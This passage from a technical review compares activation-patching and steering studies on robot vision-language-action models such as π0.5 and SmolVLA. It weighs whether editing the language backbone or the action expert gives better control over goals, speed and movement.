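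The result follows almost entirely from where they made the edit. After the expert's last layer, only a normalisation and the output matrix remain, so copying that layer's output also copies the velocity at every denoising step. The robot then replays a recording, apart from a difference in noise:

final action = recorded action + (new noise − recorded noise)

For example, if the recorded action was 0.4 and its noise was −1.0, the velocities add up to 1.4. Adding the same velocities to new noise of 0.5 gives an action of 1.9. The expert would normally correct for the different noise, but it can't here because its output is fixed.

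Grant and colleagues derive this formula themselves. When they reused the original noise, they reproduced the recorded action exactly. Two new draws of noise gave errors of length 2.18 and 3.73, compared with a length of 1.03 for the action itself. Their simulations used new noise, but the movements still resembled the recorded task, probably because the noise partly cancels out over many actions.

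In tests on a real UR10e arm that reused the noise, the arm switched to the recorded task in 26 of 26 attempts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. When the object was then moved 10 to 15 cm, the arm went to the old position in all 50 attempts, as it would have if it were replaying recorded motor commands. Without the copied activations, π0.5 reached for the object in its new position, so this test does not show that the unedited model ignores where things are.

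Partial copying is more informative about the cost of editing the expert. Grant and colleagues mixed the recorded activations with the current ones in 35 attempts at each strength:

| Share of recorded activations | Movement closer to the recorded task | Instructed task completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| 25% | 4 of 35 | 19 of 35 |
| 50% | 34 of 35 | 3 of 35 |

Khayatan and colleagues also mixed activations at half strength in the expert, usually with little loss of success. The difference is probably that they chose a slow activation to match what the robot was doing at that moment. The expert seems to do badly under large edits only when they don't fit the current movement. In another test by Grant and colleagues, reversing and tripling SAE features in π0.5's expert reduced success by 84 percentage points.

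### The same swap in both parts of SmolVLA

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from SmolVLA, where Grant and colleagues copied activations from another task into either the backbone or the expert. The robot's movement followed that other task in 78.6 percent of runs when they edited the expert and 25.6 percent when they edited the backbone. Editing the expert tended to make the arm reach for the wrong place, while editing the backbone tended to make it stall until time ran out.

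They conclude that the backbone selects the goal and the expert generates the movement. This is plausible, but the comparison is biased against the backbone. Because of how SmolVLA's code runs its layers, they copied only the feed-forward outputs instead of the whole residual stream. In their separate test with filler instructions, copying only those outputs in the early backbone layers restored the goal in 0 of 50 attempts, while copying the residual stream restored it in 44 of 50. The backbone edit in the swap may therefore have missed most of the task information.

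The 0 of 50 does not rule out neuron steering, although it also works through the feed-forward output. The test shows only that the neurons in those layers don't normally write the instruction into the residual stream, and an overwrite can add something that is not usually there.

### Where language enters the action expert

Other researchers have looked at how language affects the expert itself. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and altered the instructions. They used synonyms, more general words, reversed directions ("left" for "right"), names of absent objects and empty instructions. They then ran π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 with the altered instruction, but restored the original activation a_original in one expert layer at a time. The effect of a layer is

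effect = L(altered run with that layer restored) − L(altered run)

where L is the flow-matching loss. A negative effect means that restoring the layer brought the prediction closer to the demonstration.

Measuring this exactly takes a separate pass for every layer, so Wulff and Cangelosi mostly used an approximation based on the gradient of the loss:

effect ≈ (a_original − a_altered)·∇L

The researchers checked the approximation against exact measurements in some layers. For GR00T N1.7, the two agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.946. For π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, so the approximation is a poor guide to that model. Their map of π0.5 places the strongest effects of language in the earliest expert layers, around layer 6, and after layer 12, but it relies on this approximation.

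The exact measurements for reversed directions are more useful. In four of π0.5's expert layers, the approximation predicted that restoring the original would slightly increase the loss, but it reduced the loss by a much larger amount. Words such as "left" therefore affect what the expert computes.

No robot moved in this study. Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so the loss would increase even if the instruction was changed to "right" and the model correctly predicted a movement to the right. The results show that directional words influence the action, but not that π0.5 uses them correctly.

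### Is the backbone or the expert the bottleneck?

In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao and colleagues argue that the expert is the main bottleneck because it does not fully use what the backbone provides. They also note that studies of backbone steering had not shown broad improvements in task success. Wulff and Cangelosi instead call the backbone's understanding a "direct bottleneck", because the expert has access to the images and the instruction only through the backbone.

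Both can be right. The expert can't reliably choose the correct bowl if the backbone confuses it with another, and it can still fumble the grasp even when the backbone distinguishes the two perfectly. Wulff and Cangelosi's claim follows from the architecture, but they did not measure how many failures start in the backbone.

COAST's higher success rates show that the expert had room for improvement, but they don't show that the backbone had less room. Showing that would require applying the same gate to both networks of π0.5 and comparing the gains. The gate also helped π0-FAST, which has no action expert, so poor use of internal state is not limited to experts. Many of COAST's largest gains came from partly trained models, whose experts may not yet have learned to use the backbone well.

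Backbone steering is also compatible with COAST, because the two have different aims. Making a robot lift a mug less high only requires information about height to reach the actions. Task success depends on many things, including the grasp, the path and the release. An expert could respond well to a backbone edit for height and still fail to use other information that would have prevented a failure. The two views would conflict only if the expert largely ignored the backbone, and Grant and colleagues' results with restored instructions rule that out for goals.

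The dispute still matters for choosing where to edit. If the expert discards the backbone's information about some property, editing even well-chosen backbone neurons will not control that property. Speed could be one such property. Khayatan and colleagues could read it more accurately from SmolVLA's expert than from its backbone, and Grant and colleagues' probes recovered the robot's state about 4.5 times as well from the expert. But much of this information may arise in the expert as it forms the action, so we can't infer from these results how the expert would respond to a "slow" signal from the backbone.

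### The methods side by side

The table compares five methods, mostly using results for π0.5. The effects are not on a common scale, since each study measured something different.

| | Neurons chosen by words | Probe-based steering | Goal direction | COAST | Matched fast and slow activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies | Häon and colleagues; Buurmeijer and colleagues | Buurmeijer and colleagues | Grant and colleagues | Miao and colleagues | Khayatan and colleagues |
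| What is edited | Backbone neurons | Backbone residual stream, all tokens | Backbone residual stream, instruction tokens | Expert residual stream | Expert activations |
| When it acts | Once per chunk | Once per chunk | Once per chunk | At every denoising step (ten in π0.5) | During denoising |
| Robot data | None | 50 labelled runs | Three runs with the instruction, three with filler | 15 attempts per task | Recorded fast and slow actions |
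| Can words name the target? | Yes | Only as a label for the runs | Yes, if the robot already follows the instruction | No, the target is success | No, the target is a measured speed |
| Effect | Glass bowl chosen in 94% of runs, up from 48%, but no lifts of 20 cm | Mug held by its handle in 74% of runs, up from 14% | Chosen task completed in 113 of 150 attempts, up from 12 | LIBERO-Long success of 76%, up from 43% | Slower arm on LIBERO-Long |
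| Cost | Worse grasp of a wine bottle; real robot still picked objects up | About 1% more computing time; real robot still picked objects up | 26 fewer successes than with the true instruction | Little added delay, according to its developers | Success down from 96% to 90% |

Only the word-based neurons require no robot data. A person can therefore use them to try to make the robot do something it has never been recorded doing, although the results on lifting suggest that this may not work.

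Backbone edits are applied only once per chunk, but this saves little time, because adding a vector or multiplying by a matrix is fast compared with running either network. The loss of task success matters more. For word-based neurons, this loss is known mainly from OpenVLA, where a strong overwrite made most attempts fail. Nobody has measured it in a flow-matching model over a range of strengths.

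### The missing comparison

Separate studies have changed vertical movement in π0.5 through each network. Buurmeijer and colleagues shifted the backbone and changed the commanded vertical movement, measured as the model's immediate output. Khayatan and colleagues edited the expert and changed the arm's vertical movement over whole tasks, with some loss of success. Unlike the commanded movement, Khayatan and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish up from down, so we can't tell from these results which edit gives more control for the same loss of success.

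The two places can't be compared on speed. Khayatan and colleagues slowed the arm by intervening in the expert, but the tests of word-based neurons in the backbones of flow-matching models covered only lifting height, grasps and object choice.
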